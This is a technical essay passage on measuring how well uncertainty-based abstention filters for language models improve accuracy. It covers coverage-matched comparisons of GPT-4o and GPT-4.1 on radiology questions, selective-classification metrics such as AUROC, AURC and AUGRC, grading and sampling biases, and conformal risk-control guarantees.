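Voting across samples often changes few of a stronger model's answers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) sampled five answers to each of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Leading models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions, and when they were wrong they usually repeated the same wrong answer. For GPT-5, voting corrected 18 answers and made none wrong, a gain of 1.7 points. Small models gained 3.9 to 4.9 points, but voting changed many of their answers in both directions. For one 7-billion-parameter model, it corrected 98 answers and changed 58 right answers to wrong ones.

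*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) finds that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike, which weakens voting, but also makes them less frequent. Seven methods that weight votes by confidence, tested on eight models and five question sets, never beat a plain majority vote by a statistically significant margin.

These studies mostly measure the gain over a single random sample. The radiology study grades a low-temperature answer, which usually matches the most common meaning, so voting would probably add less there. Evaluators who have drawn 15 samples can check this by grading the answer from the largest cluster for every question.

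Disagreement can also trigger a second attempt instead of a refusal. Arana and colleagues tested this on 520 pairings of prompt and model, where the majority answer was right 80.6% of the time. When the samples disagreed, they asked the model again with an instruction to reason step by step. Accuracy rose to 92.3% with every question answered, while refusing the same questions would have given 90.5% accuracy at 81% coverage. Making a second attempt on every question raised accuracy to 100%, but making one only when the samples disagreed used 22% fewer tokens.

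The figures imply that the second attempt was right on all 99 pairings where the samples had disagreed, including 61 where the majority had been wrong. Few tasks allow such a reliable second attempt. Arana and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not ask for step-by-step reasoning in the first attempt, so part of the gain may come from the better prompt. Entropy identified 61 of the 101 errors but missed the other 40, where the samples agreed on a wrong answer.

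## Comparing systems that answer different questions

At a threshold of 0.3, GPT-4o answers 334 questions and gets 76.3% right, while GPT-4.1 answers 499 and gets 68.3% right. With its threshold raised to 0.6, GPT-4o also answers 499 questions, but it gets 329 right (65.9%), compared with 341 for GPT-4.1.

The same threshold can be stricter for one model than for another, because one model's samples may vary more at the same temperature. Wienholt and colleagues saw this in their results and recommend calibrating the threshold for each model. An evaluator can instead match coverage by adjusting the thresholds until both systems answer the same number of questions.

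The order may still depend on which coverage the evaluator picks. GPT-4.1 certainly leads at 626 questions, where it gives 378 right answers. GPT-4o has only 365 right answers in the whole set, so even a perfect filter could not bring it level. The published tables are not enough to determine the order at 334 questions. GPT-4.1 would have to refuse another 165 questions to reach that coverage, and it would match or beat GPT-4o's 255 right answers if it had been right on at most 86 of the refused questions. GPT-4o was right on 74 of the 165 questions it lost when its threshold fell from 0.6 to 0.3. GPT-4.1 could therefore lead at 334 questions too, but confirming this would require its entropy for each question.

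At 499 questions the lead is 12 right answers, or 2.4 percentage points. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

### Equal numbers of different questions

Matching coverage equalises how many questions the systems answer, but not which ones.

| Right answers / questions answered | GPT-4o, DSE at most 0.6 | GPT-4.1, DSE at most 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of scan | 102/125 (81.6%) | 98/115 (85.2%) |
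| Plane | 89/124 (71.8%) | 91/117 (77.8%) |
| Organ | 83/116 (71.6%) | 92/110 (83.6%) |
| Abnormality | 9/27 (33.3%) | 3/31 (9.7%) |
| Angiography | 10/16 (62.5%) | 13/21 (61.9%) |
| CT | 11/29 (37.9%) | 14/31 (45.2%) |
| MR | 13/34 (38.2%) | 12/42 (28.6%) |
| Radiography | 12/28 (42.9%) | 18/32 (56.2%) |
| All | 329/499 (65.9%) | 341/499 (68.3%) |

GPT-4.1 answers 23 fewer questions than GPT-4o in the three easy categories at the top and 23 more in the five harder ones, so its set is harder and its 2.4-point lead understates its advantage. If GPT-4.1 kept its accuracy in each category but had GPT-4o's mix of questions, it would score 70.4%, a lead of 4.4 points. If GPT-4o instead had GPT-4.1's mix, it would score 64.4%, and GPT-4.1 would lead by 3.9 points. Some of the categories are very small, so the direction of the correction is more reliable than its size.

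Given the counts, the two sets must share at least 359 of the 499 questions, because both filters keep nearly all the questions about type of scan, plane and organ. They can share at most 476.

### Comparing only the questions both systems answer

An evaluator with results for individual questions could compare the models on only the questions that pass both filters, which removes differences in the question mix. But whether a question passes both filters depends partly on how certain each model was, and this creates a different bias.

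Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Model A has a strict filter that keeps 50 questions, of which A gets 45 right. Model B answers all 100, so the common set is A's 50 questions. B gets about 30 of these right, because A's certainty is unrelated to B's errors. A scores 90% and B about 60% on this set, although the models are equally accurate over all 100 questions.

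The errors of real models are correlated because some questions are hard for every model. This reduces the bias, but the common set still favours the system whose filter removed more of its own errors. It also leaves out every question that only one system answered, and a user may value a system for those questions. If the evaluator has the withheld answers, grading both models on all four groups makes better use of the paired data: questions that both answer, that only A answers, that only B answers, and that neither answers.

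### Between random refusal and a perfect filter

Retained accuracy depends on both the quality of the model's answers and the quality of its filter. To judge the filter alone, an evaluator can compare it with two reference filters at the same coverage. A filter that refuses questions at random leaves accuracy, on average, at A, the model's accuracy on all questions. A perfect filter refuses wrong answers first and reaches an accuracy of min(1, A/c), where c is coverage.

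| 499 questions answered | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random refusal | 51.7% | 54.8% |
| Entropy filter | 65.9% | 68.3% |
| Perfect filter | 73.1% | 77.6% |
| Share of the distance covered | 66% | 59% |

GPT-4o's filter sorts right from wrong answers somewhat better, but GPT-4.1 still gives more right answers because its accuracy before filtering is 3.1 points higher. Filtering adds 14.2 points for GPT-4o and 13.5 for GPT-4.1, which reduces the lead to 2.4 points. The filters also differ little in how many right answers they withhold, with GPT-4o withholding 36 and GPT-4.1 withholding 46. Someone choosing a system to use at this coverage would prefer GPT-4.1, while someone studying uncertainty scores would be more interested in GPT-4o.

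The share of the distance changes with coverage, so it can only be compared between systems that answer equally often. For GPT-4o's filter, the share is 66% at 499 answered questions but 51% at 334.

### What keeps a filter from being perfect

Rabanser and Papernot's selective-classification gap measures how far a filter falls short of a perfect one. At 499 questions, the gap is 7.2 points for GPT-4o and 9.2 points for GPT-4.1.

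When each answer is either right or wrong, the meaning of the gap depends on coverage. If coverage is at least as high as full accuracy, a perfect filter withholds no right answers, so the gap is the number of right answers the actual filter withholds divided by the number of questions answered. For GPT-4o, this is 36/499. If coverage is lower than full accuracy, a perfect filter lets through no wrong answers, so the gap is the error rate among the answered questions. For GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.3, this is 79/334.

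Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper bound on the gap with terms for five sources:

- Irreducible noise, where the input does not determine the right answer. A single image slice may fit two diagnoses, for example.
- Approximation error, where the model is too limited to learn the best rule for the task.
- Ranking error, where the score accepts some questions with a low chance of a right answer ahead of others with a higher chance.
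- Statistical noise from a finite test set, which shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of questions.
- Practical slack, mainly from incomplete training and from differences between the training data and the questions the system meets in use.

A larger model may both reduce approximation error and produce a better ranking, so an evaluator cannot always attribute a given part of the gap to one cause.

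Rabanser and Papernot also count ties between scores as a minor part of the practical slack. They bound the loss from ties by the size of the largest tied group divided by the size of the test set. With semantic entropy, that group can be very large. In the earlier worked example, 65 of 100 questions had zero entropy, so the bound allows a loss of up to 65 points. They suggest using higher numerical precision or adding a little random noise, but neither would help much here. The ties come from identical sample counts, which higher precision cannot separate, and noise only picks among the tied questions at random.

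Rescaling generally cannot repair the ranking, because it leaves the questions in the same order. Temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, can sometimes change the order. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, a model gives three options probabilities of about 58%, 21% and 21% on one question and 51%, 46% and 3% on another. Dividing the model's raw outputs by 3 changes the leading probabilities to 41.1% and 42.8%, so the answer to the second question now looks more certain. Such reversals need a particular pattern of probabilities, and in their experiments on image classifiers, temperature scaling left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most.

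They also suggest testing whether a better ranking is possible by training a second predictor to recognise the model's errors. If it recognises them better than the existing score does, the score is missing information that the evaluator could use. This was the case for Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, where a trained probe did better than semantic entropy.

### One number for all thresholds

Matched coverage compares systems at one coverage level. Researchers who compare many uncertainty scores usually want a single number that summarizes performance across all thresholds, but the common metrics measure different things.

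AUROC measures only how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, is the error rate among answered questions averaged over all coverages, so lower is better. AURAC, which Farquhar and colleagues used for semantic entropy, averages accuracy instead, and it equals one minus AURC when both use the same coverages. Excess AURC subtracts the AURC that a perfect filter would get on the same answers, so it is the total area of the selective-classification gap.

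AUGRC replaces the error rate among answered questions with the undetected error rate, which is the number of wrong answers given divided by the number of questions asked. At a threshold of 0.3, this rate is 79/706 (11.2%) for GPT-4o and 158/706 (22.4%) for GPT-4.1. AUGRC averages the rate over all coverages, and a lower value is again better.

The table gives each measure's value for a random and a perfect filter on a large test set. A is full accuracy and ln is the natural logarithm.

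| Measure | Random filter | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| AURC | 1 − A | (1 − A) + A ln A |
| AURAC | A | A − A ln A |
| Excess AURC | −A ln A | 0 |
| AUGRC | (1 − A)/2 | (1 − A)²/2 |

Only AUROC gives a random filter the same score for every model, and a perfect filter the same score for every model. A model that is right 90% of the time has an AURAC of 0.90 with a random filter, while a model that is right 50% of the time cannot exceed 0.85 even with a perfect one. This dependence on the model's accuracy is reasonable if AURAC is meant to rate the whole system, but it means a high AURAC is not evidence of a good uncertainty score.

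AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it can rise when a system gets worse. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, demonstrated this with an image classifier tested on 10,000 pictures. They changed its least certain right answers to wrong ones and left everything else alone. The altered classifier cannot be better than the original at any threshold.

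| Right answers made wrong | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 0.937 | 0.438% |
| 20 | 95.1% | 0.942 | 0.439% |
| 100 | 94.3% | 0.958 | 0.456% |
| 300 | 92.3% | 0.981 | 0.605% |

AUROC improved at every step because the new errors were easy to detect, while AURC got worse, as it should. Ding and colleagues warn that relying on AUROC encourages researchers to accept lower accuracy in return for better-looking uncertainty estimates. The same could happen with language models if a change in training replaced low-confidence right answers with low-confidence wrong ones.

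Excess AURC was meant to remove the influence of full accuracy, but the table shows that it does not. A random filter has an excess AURC of 0.35 on a model with 50% accuracy and 0.09 on one with 90%, although it is equally uninformative in both cases. This matters for some of Rabanser and Papernot's results on language models. They tested Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the first answer token as the score.

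| | Full accuracy | Excess AURC | Random filter's excess AURC | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 35% |
| ARC-Challenge, 12B | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 35% |
| MMLU, 4B | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 35% |
| MMLU, 12B | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 37% |

Rabanser and Papernot conclude from the excess AURC that greater capacity reduces the gap. This is true of the gap's absolute size, but the last two columns, calculated from their accuracies, show that a random filter's gap shrinks by about as much. The larger model therefore sorts its answers no better than the smaller one does, relative to random refusal.

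The radiology tables divide each model's questions into three entropy bands, which is too coarse to calculate these areas exactly. Treating all the questions in a band as tied gives an AUROC of 0.77 for GPT-4o and 0.70 for GPT-4.1. The AUGRC values are almost equal, at 17.4% and 17.6%, because GPT-4.1's higher accuracy offsets its weaker sorting. But GPT-4.1 has 499 questions in its lowest band, and GPT-4o has 334. Exact entropies would break more of GPT-4.1's ties and could give it the better AUGRC.

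### The dispute over AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) proposed AUGRC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* because they think AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high certainty. AURC averages error rates across all levels of coverage, and each rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions answered. At low coverage the system answers few questions, so a single wrong answer produces a high error rate. AUGRC avoids this by dividing by the number of questions asked.

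Zhou and colleagues derived a formula for the size of the effect. AURC is the average error with each wrong answer weighted by −ln(1 − z), where z is the share of answers less certain than that one. In AUGRC, the weight is z.

| The wrong answer is more certain than | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of answers | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 50% of answers | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% of answers | 2.30 | 0.90 |
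| 99% of answers | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% of answers | 6.91 | 1.00 |

AURC and AUGRC both give a wrong answer more weight when the system is more confident in it. This weight never exceeds 1 in AUGRC but has no upper limit in AURC.

As a result, AURC can improve even when both the model and the ranking get worse. Traub and colleagues show this with 20 predictions, and the similar example below is easy to check by hand. It ranks answers from 1 (most certain) to 20 (least certain).

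| Ranks of the wrong answers | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 20 | 90% | 0.50 | 18.2% | 5.25% |
| 10 and 11 | 90% | 0.50 | 7.2% | 5.25% |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 85% | 0.41 | 13.3% | 9.0% |

The last row's system has lower accuracy and AUROC than the top row's, but a better AURC. A single error at rank 1 accounts for most of the top row's AURC.

AUGRC cannot behave this way, because on a large test set it depends only on AUROC and full accuracy:

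AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · A · (1 − A) + (1 − A)²/2.

AUGRC always falls when either AUROC or A rises and the other stays fixed. Twice the AUGRC is the probability that, on two questions drawn at random, the system either gets both wrong or gets only one wrong and is more certain of that wrong answer than of the right one.

Traub and colleagues tested whether the choice matters in practice by ranking 13 confidence scores for image classifiers on six datasets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. The three best scores changed with the measure on five of the six datasets. Each measure gave stable rankings across 500 resampled versions of each test set, so noise in the test data does not explain the disagreement. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one method had higher accuracy and a higher AUROC than another but a worse AURC. The first method made 446 errors, and four with very high confidence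 were mostly responsible for its worse AURC. The pictures behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so AURC may also magnify mistakes in the reference answers.

A change in the rankings shows that the measures disagree, but not which one an evaluator should prefer. Ding and colleagues defend AURC because it accounts for both accuracy and ranking, reflects the trade-off an operator faces, and works for tasks where error is a matter of degree. AUGRC shares these advantages, but Ding and colleagues were arguing against AUROC, several years before Traub and colleagues proposed AUGRC. Zhou and colleagues defend AURC on statistical grounds, proving that the usual estimate approaches the true value as the test set grows and showing that researchers can train a classifier to reduce AURC directly. These results concern how well a test set estimates AURC, and leave open whether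 its weights suit a particular use.

The heavy weights are most justified for a system that will answer only the questions it is most certain about, because a few confidently wrong answers can decide whether it meets its error target. But an operator who knows the intended coverage can read the risk at that point on the risk–coverage curve, without averaging over coverages the system will never use. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC when only some coverages matter.

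Ties in semantic entropy are another reason to be careful with AURC. In the earlier worked example, 65 questions have zero entropy and the model is wrong on 15 of them. If the software keeps tied questions in file order, AURC could differ by as much as 35 percentage points, and AUGRC by up to 7.5, depending on whether those 15 come first or last. Neither difference reflects how well the filter works, and evaluators can remove both by giving every tied question the average error rate of its group.

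### When the measures must agree

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers that the filter accepts against the share of wrong answers it accepts, as the threshold moves. Ding and colleagues prove that if two systems have the same full accuracy, one has the better ROC curve everywhere exactly when it has the better risk–coverage curve everywhere.

Two systems with equal accuracy have the same numbers of right and wrong answers to sort. If both accept 50 questions and one makes fewer errors among them, it has also accepted more right answers, so it is better on both axes of the ROC curve.

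The theorem applies whenever an evaluator compares two scores on the same set of answers, such as entropy and the share of samples in the largest cluster. It does not apply to a comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-4.1, because they have different numbers of right answers (365 and 387). It also doesn't cover curves that cross. The systems in the top two rows of the 20-answer example have equal accuracy and equal AUROC, but their curves cross and their AURCs differ by 11 points. An evaluator can see such crossings by plotting the curves, but not from any single area.

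### Accuracy if the system had answered everything

Sometimes an evaluator wants to compare the models behind two filters but can see only the answers that pass. For this purpose, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, define a counterfactual score, which is the average score a system would have received if it had not been allowed to refuse. When each answer is scored as right or wrong, this score equals full accuracy.

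One of their examples is a hospital choosing between commercial radiology assistants that refuse some images and leave them to a radiologist. The hospital expects that radiologists will sometimes be unable to decide either, and that it will then have to fall back on the assistant's withheld answer. An assistant that is slightly worse on the images it accepts but much better on those it refuses could be the safer choice.

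Choe and colleagues treat refusals as missing data, much as survey researchers treat people who do not respond. Without further assumptions, the missing answers could all be right or all be wrong. At a threshold of 0.3, GPT-4o's accuracy on all questions could therefore be anywhere from 36% to 89%, and GPT-4.1's anywhere from 48% to 78%. Because these ranges overlap, the visible answers alone are not enough to rank the models.

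An estimate is possible under two conditions. The first is that the answers are missing at random, which means that for any given question, whether the system refuses is independent of whether its answer would be right. Choe and colleagues prove that this holds when the test questions are independent of the training data, because the system then has no access to the reference answer. In the radiology study, the samples used to calculate entropy are also separate from the low-temperature answer that is graded. The condition would be less likely to hold for a system that shows the majority answer from those same samples, because on a question the model gets right 70% of the time, a batch with strong agreement is more likely to have the right majority than a batch with a close split.

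The other condition, positivity, requires every question to have some minimum chance above zero of being answered, so that the evaluator can learn about each kind of question from the times the system answers it. A fixed threshold on a fixed score breaks this condition because the system always refuses the same questions, and the evaluator never sees how it would have done on them.

Semantic entropy is slightly different because it is calculated from random samples, so a question just above the threshold may pass on another attempt. Questions far above it will rarely pass. If a model spreads its probability equally over four meanings, a set of 15 samples will have a DSE of 0.3 or less only about once in 7,000 attempts, so an evaluator would need a very large number of attempts to see enough of those answers.

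Where both conditions hold, Choe and colleagues estimate the score in two steps. They train one model to predict the score from the question, using only the answered questions, and another to predict the chance that the system answers. They then average

m(x) + (a / p(x)) · (s − m(x))

over all questions, where m(x) is the predicted score, p(x) is the predicted chance of an answer, s is the observed score, and a is 1 if the system answered and 0 if it refused. The first term fills in a prediction for every question. The second corrects it with the observed answers, and gives more weight to answers on questions the system usually refuses. The method is called doubly robust, and it tolerates moderate errors in both prediction models because its own error depends on the product of theirs.

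In a simulation with 2,000 cases, one classifier had a full accuracy of 86% and another 74%. On the cases they answered, their accuracies were closer, at 86% and 81%, and their coverages were 55% and 62%. With random forest prediction models, the doubly robust method's 95% confidence intervals missed the true difference in 5% of 1,000 runs, as intended. When predictions were filled in without the correction, the intervals missed it in 64% of runs. With linear prediction models, which could not represent the pattern of refusals, the doubly robust intervals missed it every time. The method is therefore only as reliable as the prediction models an evaluator can fit. Predicting whether a vision-language model will answer a question correctly, given the question's text and image, is much harder than making predictions in this two-dimensional simulation.

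Choe and colleagues also compared two versions of one image classifier that differed only in a fixed threshold. On the Brier score, which grades predicted probabilities, the stricter version scored 0.06 higher on the images it answered, but its coverage was 20 points lower. Their method correctly found no evidence of a difference in the counterfactual score, even though fixed thresholds violate positivity. They say the method worked because the versions refused similar images and happened to have similar scores on them, which an evaluator could not have known from the visible answers.

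For systems that must refuse deterministically, Choe and colleagues mention restricting the estimate to questions the system has a reasonable chance of answering. The result is then valid only for those questions, which leaves out the hardest ones. They prefer an audit rule that requires vendors to give their systems at least an agreed minimum probability of answering each question.

An evaluator who can see the withheld answers, as Wienholt and colleagues could, needs none of this. The counterfactual scores in their study are the full accuracies, 51.7% for GPT-4o and 54.8% for GPT-4.1. An operator who keeps the withheld answers can also grade a random sample of them without showing any to users. For GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.3, grading 60 of the 372 withheld answers would typically let the operator estimate their accuracy to within about 11 percentage points and full accuracy to within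 about 6.

The right score for choosing a system depends on what happens to the answers it withholds. Condessa and colleagues proposed a "classification quality" score, which adds the right answers given to the wrong answers withheld. Choe and colleagues show that it can reverse a ranking by full accuracy, as it does in the radiology study. At a threshold of 0.3, GPT-4o scores 73.2% and GPT-4.1 scores 71.1%, although GPT-4.1 has the higher full accuracy. Classification quality is suitable if a radiologist reviews every refused question, because withholding a wrong answer is then a success. If users may later see or rely on the withheld answers, the counterfactual score is the better guide.

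## How measurement can inflate the gain

The comparisons so far take the grades, the entropies and the threshold as given, but errors in any of them change the measured gain. Some errors make a filter look weaker than it is, while others make a filter that does nothing appear to raise accuracy.

### Grading errors that depend on uncertainty

Suppose a grader marks 5% of right answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers right, regardless of the answers' entropy. A true accuracy of K is then measured as 0.05 + 0.9K. The 0.05 is the same before and after filtering, so it cancels, and the measured gain is nine-tenths of the true gain. GPT-4o's gain of 24.6 points at a threshold of 0.3 would be measured as 22.1.

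Grading errors can create an apparent gain if their rate varies with entropy. Suppose a filter refuses half the questions, but the model is right on 60% of both halves, so filtering doesn't improve accuracy. The refused answers are longer, and the grader marks a fifth of the correct ones wrong because of their length. Measured accuracy is then 60% on the retained questions, 48% on the refused ones and 54% overall, so the filter appears to raise accuracy by 6 percentage points.

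Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that the same distinction holds for AUROC. Let a be the share of answers graded right that really are right, and b the share graded wrong that really are wrong. For random errors, their formula simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) · (true AUROC − 0.5).

If a and b are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. Random errors pull the AUROC of every uncertainty score towards 0.5 by the same factor, so with enough questions the better score still has the higher AUROC. Errors that correlate with one score raise or lower that score's AUROC in particular, which can reverse the ranking.

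Santilli and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by comparing seven grading functions across four question sets, four models and eight uncertainty methods. Some functions count the words an answer shares with the reference, some compare numerical representations of the two texts, and some use another language model to judge the answer. The ranking of the uncertainty methods changed with the grading function.

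Santilli and colleagues identified answer length as the main cause. Some uncertainty methods multiply the probabilities of all the tokens, so longer answers look less certain. ROUGE-L F1, a common measure of word overlap, tends to give longer answers lower marks even when they are right. If a method and a grader both penalise length, their scores will correlate for reasons unrelated to correctness. When Santilli and colleagues used length alone as an uncertainty score, it was competitive under most word-based and representation-based grading but came last under language-model judges.

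Semantic entropy may have some of this bias when it uses sequence probabilities. DSE avoids that source of bias because it uses only counts, but longer answers may also contain more details on which the samples can differ.

Four people graded each of 450 answers from one of the models, and the language-model judges agreed with them best. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend using such judges, but only after checking them against human grades on the task at hand. They warn against using the same model to judge the answers and compute the uncertainty score, because its errors in the two roles are likely to correlate.

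In the radiology study, people checked the grades, but the model under test clustered its own samples. Wienholt and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest clustering with an external, clinically validated model. Poor clustering does not by itself inflate the gain. If GPT-4o wrongly treats two diagnoses as equivalent, it merges their clusters, and the filter may answer a question it should have refused. The grades stay the same, so the study still correctly measures how well the flawed filter works.

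The measured gain would be too high if GPT-4o also decided the final grades. It could then treat two different diagnoses as equivalent both when clustering and when grading, so a wrong answer with low entropy would count as right. An automatic GPT-based check did first compare the answers with the reference answers, so there is a small risk that human reviewers missed some of these errors. Evaluators can reduce the risk further by hiding the entropy and the sampled answers from the graders.

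### Estimating entropy from few samples

A small sample can miss some of the model's meanings, and it also distorts the shares of the meanings it includes, which further lowers the measured entropy on average. If a model gives two meanings equal probability, its true entropy in base 10 is 0.301. Two sampled answers will have the same meaning half the time, giving a DSE of 0, and different meanings half the time, giving a DSE of 0.301. The average DSE is 0.151, half the true value.

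The bias shrinks as the number of samples grows, but it can still matter with 15 samples. If a model spreads its probability equally over four meanings, the true entropy is 0.602. The highest DSE that 15 samples over four clusters can give is 0.599, from a 4–4–4–3 split, so a filter with a threshold of 0.6 will never reject this question, even though its true entropy is above the threshold.

Drawing more samples lowers coverage at a fixed threshold, which usually raises accuracy on the remaining questions. An evaluator could mistake this effect of extra refusals for better error detection. Comparing sample sizes at equal coverage avoids this mistake.

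To correct the bias, McCabe and colleagues borrow a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Clusters with only one sample suggest that further sampling would reveal more meanings. If k is the number of clusters, n the number of samples and f the number of clusters with a single sample, one estimate of the total number of meanings is k·n/(n − f). For a 12–1–1–1 split this gives 4 × 15/12 = 5 meanings, one more than appeared in the 15 samples. For a 12–3 split it gives 2, because neither cluster has just one sample.

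Their method combines this estimate with another that uses the entailment checker's probabilities, then adjusts the entropy. With ten samples, the adjusted entropy was closer to the 100-sample value for all 20 pairings of five models and four question sets. On the biomedical set BioASQ, the mean squared error for Gemma 3 12B fell from 1.79 to 0.69. The adjusted entropy also detected wrong answers better than ordinary DSE, but the estimated number of meanings did at least as well as the adjusted entropy. A more accurate entropy is therefore not necessarily the best score for a filter.

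McCabe and colleagues took the clusters as given. Clusters that are too fine raise the entropy estimate, so the whole procedure can overestimate semantic entropy even though the formula tends to underestimate it.

Where token probabilities are available, they can partly replace extra samples. If a model gives the sentence "It's Paris" a probability of 0.7, the meaning "Paris" must have a probability of at least 0.7, however few samples the operator has drawn. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) builds this constraint into a Bayesian estimator. The estimator starts with a range of plausible distributions over meanings, narrows the range with each sample, and averages the entropy over the distributions that remain. It also uses 200 training questions to learn how many meanings a question typically has.

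Averaged over the 12 pairings of three models and four question sets, the estimator's AUROC with two samples was 0.75, against 0.68 for DSE. With five samples the figures were 0.78 and 0.76, so the advantage was larger with fewer samples. The estimator can also keep sampling until the uncertainty in its entropy estimate is small enough, which gives harder questions more samples. With this rule it needed 59% as many samples as the usual method to reach the same AUROC.

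### Choosing the threshold on the test questions

An evaluator who tries several thresholds and reports the one with the highest accuracy is partly selecting for luck. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and its uncertainty score is unrelated to whether an answer is right. One threshold keeps 50 test questions and a stricter one keeps 25 of those. Each set has an accuracy of 60% on average, but the higher of the two accuracies is about 63% on average. The overstatement grows with the number of thresholds or scores tried. If the evaluator tries ten such scores that are independent of one another, each keeping 50 questions, the highest accuracy will be about 71% on average.

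To avoid this, the evaluator can choose the threshold on a calibration set of graded questions, fix it, and then measure accuracy on different questions. The same applies to choosing the score, the number of samples and the clustering prompt. If the filter includes a trained component, its training questions should be separate too. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge a mild bias of this kind, because they trained their probe and the model that combines it with entropy on the same questions.

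The radiology study largely avoids this problem because Wienholt and colleagues set its thresholds as fractions of the maximum entropy rather than by accuracy. They advise operators to calibrate the threshold on separate data for each clinical use. If an operator adopts 0.3 for GPT-4o because it gave 76.3% accuracy in the study, that figure is a less reliable forecast of the accuracy they will get, even if their own questions are similar.

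Choosing the threshold on a separate calibration set keeps that choice from inflating the test result, but it does not ensure that the filter meets its target error rate. Phillips and colleagues used a separate set, yet Ministral's error rate on BioASQ remained well above the strict targets, mainly because of confidently wrong answers. They also chose the loosest threshold that met the target on the calibration questions, which left no margin in case the error rate on those questions happened to be low.

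### What a risk guarantee promises

Conformal and risk-control methods add such a margin. Salem and colleagues use one with a limit of 10% on the error rate among answered questions and a 5% chance of missing that limit. It works with any uncertainty score, and the version with a single threshold has four steps:

1. The operator collects calibration questions from the population the system will serve and grades the model's answers.
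2. For each candidate threshold, the operator counts the questions the system would answer and the errors among them.
3. From these counts, the operator calculates the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. If the true error rate equalled this bound, a result with so few errors would occur only 5% of the time.
4. The operator adopts the loosest threshold whose bound is at most 10%.

With 100 answered questions, a threshold passes with four errors but fails with five, even though a 5% error rate is half the 10% limit. With fewer than 29 answered questions, no threshold can pass, even with no errors.

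For 95% of possible calibration sets, the true error rate among answered questions is guaranteed to be at most 10%. This rate is an average over future questions from the same population, so an individual answer, or a whole category of answers, may have much more than a 10% chance of being wrong. No level of coverage is guaranteed, and if no threshold passes, the system refuses every question.

Choosing among many thresholds weakens the calculation, because each one is another chance to pass by luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that when the calibration data determined the threshold, meeting the limit on that same data does not by itself justify the guarantee. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% among the candidate thresholds, but this requires more answers. With 100 candidates,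 the smallest error-free set that could pass would grow from 29 answers to 73.

Salem and colleagues randomly split a set of science questions into calibration and test halves 500 times. With a single threshold, the error rate on the test half exceeded the 10% limit in 9% to 11% of trials, depending on the model. They attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions. Choosing among 100 thresholds probably contributed, as did chance variation in the test half, where the observed error rate can exceed 10% even if the true rate does not.

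The error rate among answered questions also violates an assumption of standard conformal risk control, that the loss moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. Accepting one more right answer lowers this error rate and accepting one more wrong answer raises it, as *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to such cases and treats a classifier that may abstain as a main example. For general losses, its guarantee lets the expected loss exceed the limit by an amount that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of calibration questions.

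### Groups and changes in the question mix

A guarantee about the average error rate depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a filter answers 90% of easy questions with a 2% error rate and 60% of hard questions with a 20% error rate. If 70% of the questions are easy, the overall error rate among answered questions is 6.0%. If only 30% are easy, it is 13.0%. A guarantee of at most 10% error based on the first mix would therefore fail on the second, even though the model, the threshold and the error rate on each kind of question are unchanged.

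Salem and colleagues created a milder change by calibrating on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then testing on a set in which half were hard and 17% easy. This was the experiment in which a single threshold broke the limit in up to 47% of trials. They defined difficulty by the same score the filter used, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they defined it by another model's score, the single threshold still broke the limit in 31% to 39% of trials.

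Their hierarchical method gives every group of questions its own threshold. The groups form levels, such as all questions at the top and easy, medium and hard ones below. To make the guarantee hold for every group at once, the method divides the 5% chance of failure by the number of groups. With five groups, each gets 1%, and an error-free set needs at least 44 answers to pass instead of 29.

The system tries the most specific group's threshold first. If that group has no valid threshold, or the question does not pass it, the system tries the next broader group. The method calibrates each broader threshold only on questions that the narrower groups left unanswered, because the system will apply it only to such questions. These questions tend to be harder, so the broader thresholds become stricter.

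The full guarantee requires separate calibration questions for each level. In their experiments, Salem and colleagues reused the same questions across levels to keep coverage higher. They estimate that this adds a chance of failure below 1% on average, but up to 34% in the worst case on the small science set.

The hierarchical method had a perfect record in 500 trials for two models, but its coverage was much lower, which explains most of that record. When Salem and colleagues set a single threshold to give the same coverage under the changed mix, the worst-off group exceeded the limit in 1.0% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 1.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, exactly as often as with the hierarchical method. An operator using a single threshold would not have known in advance how low to set the coverage, whereas the hierarchical method finds a safe level from the calibration data.

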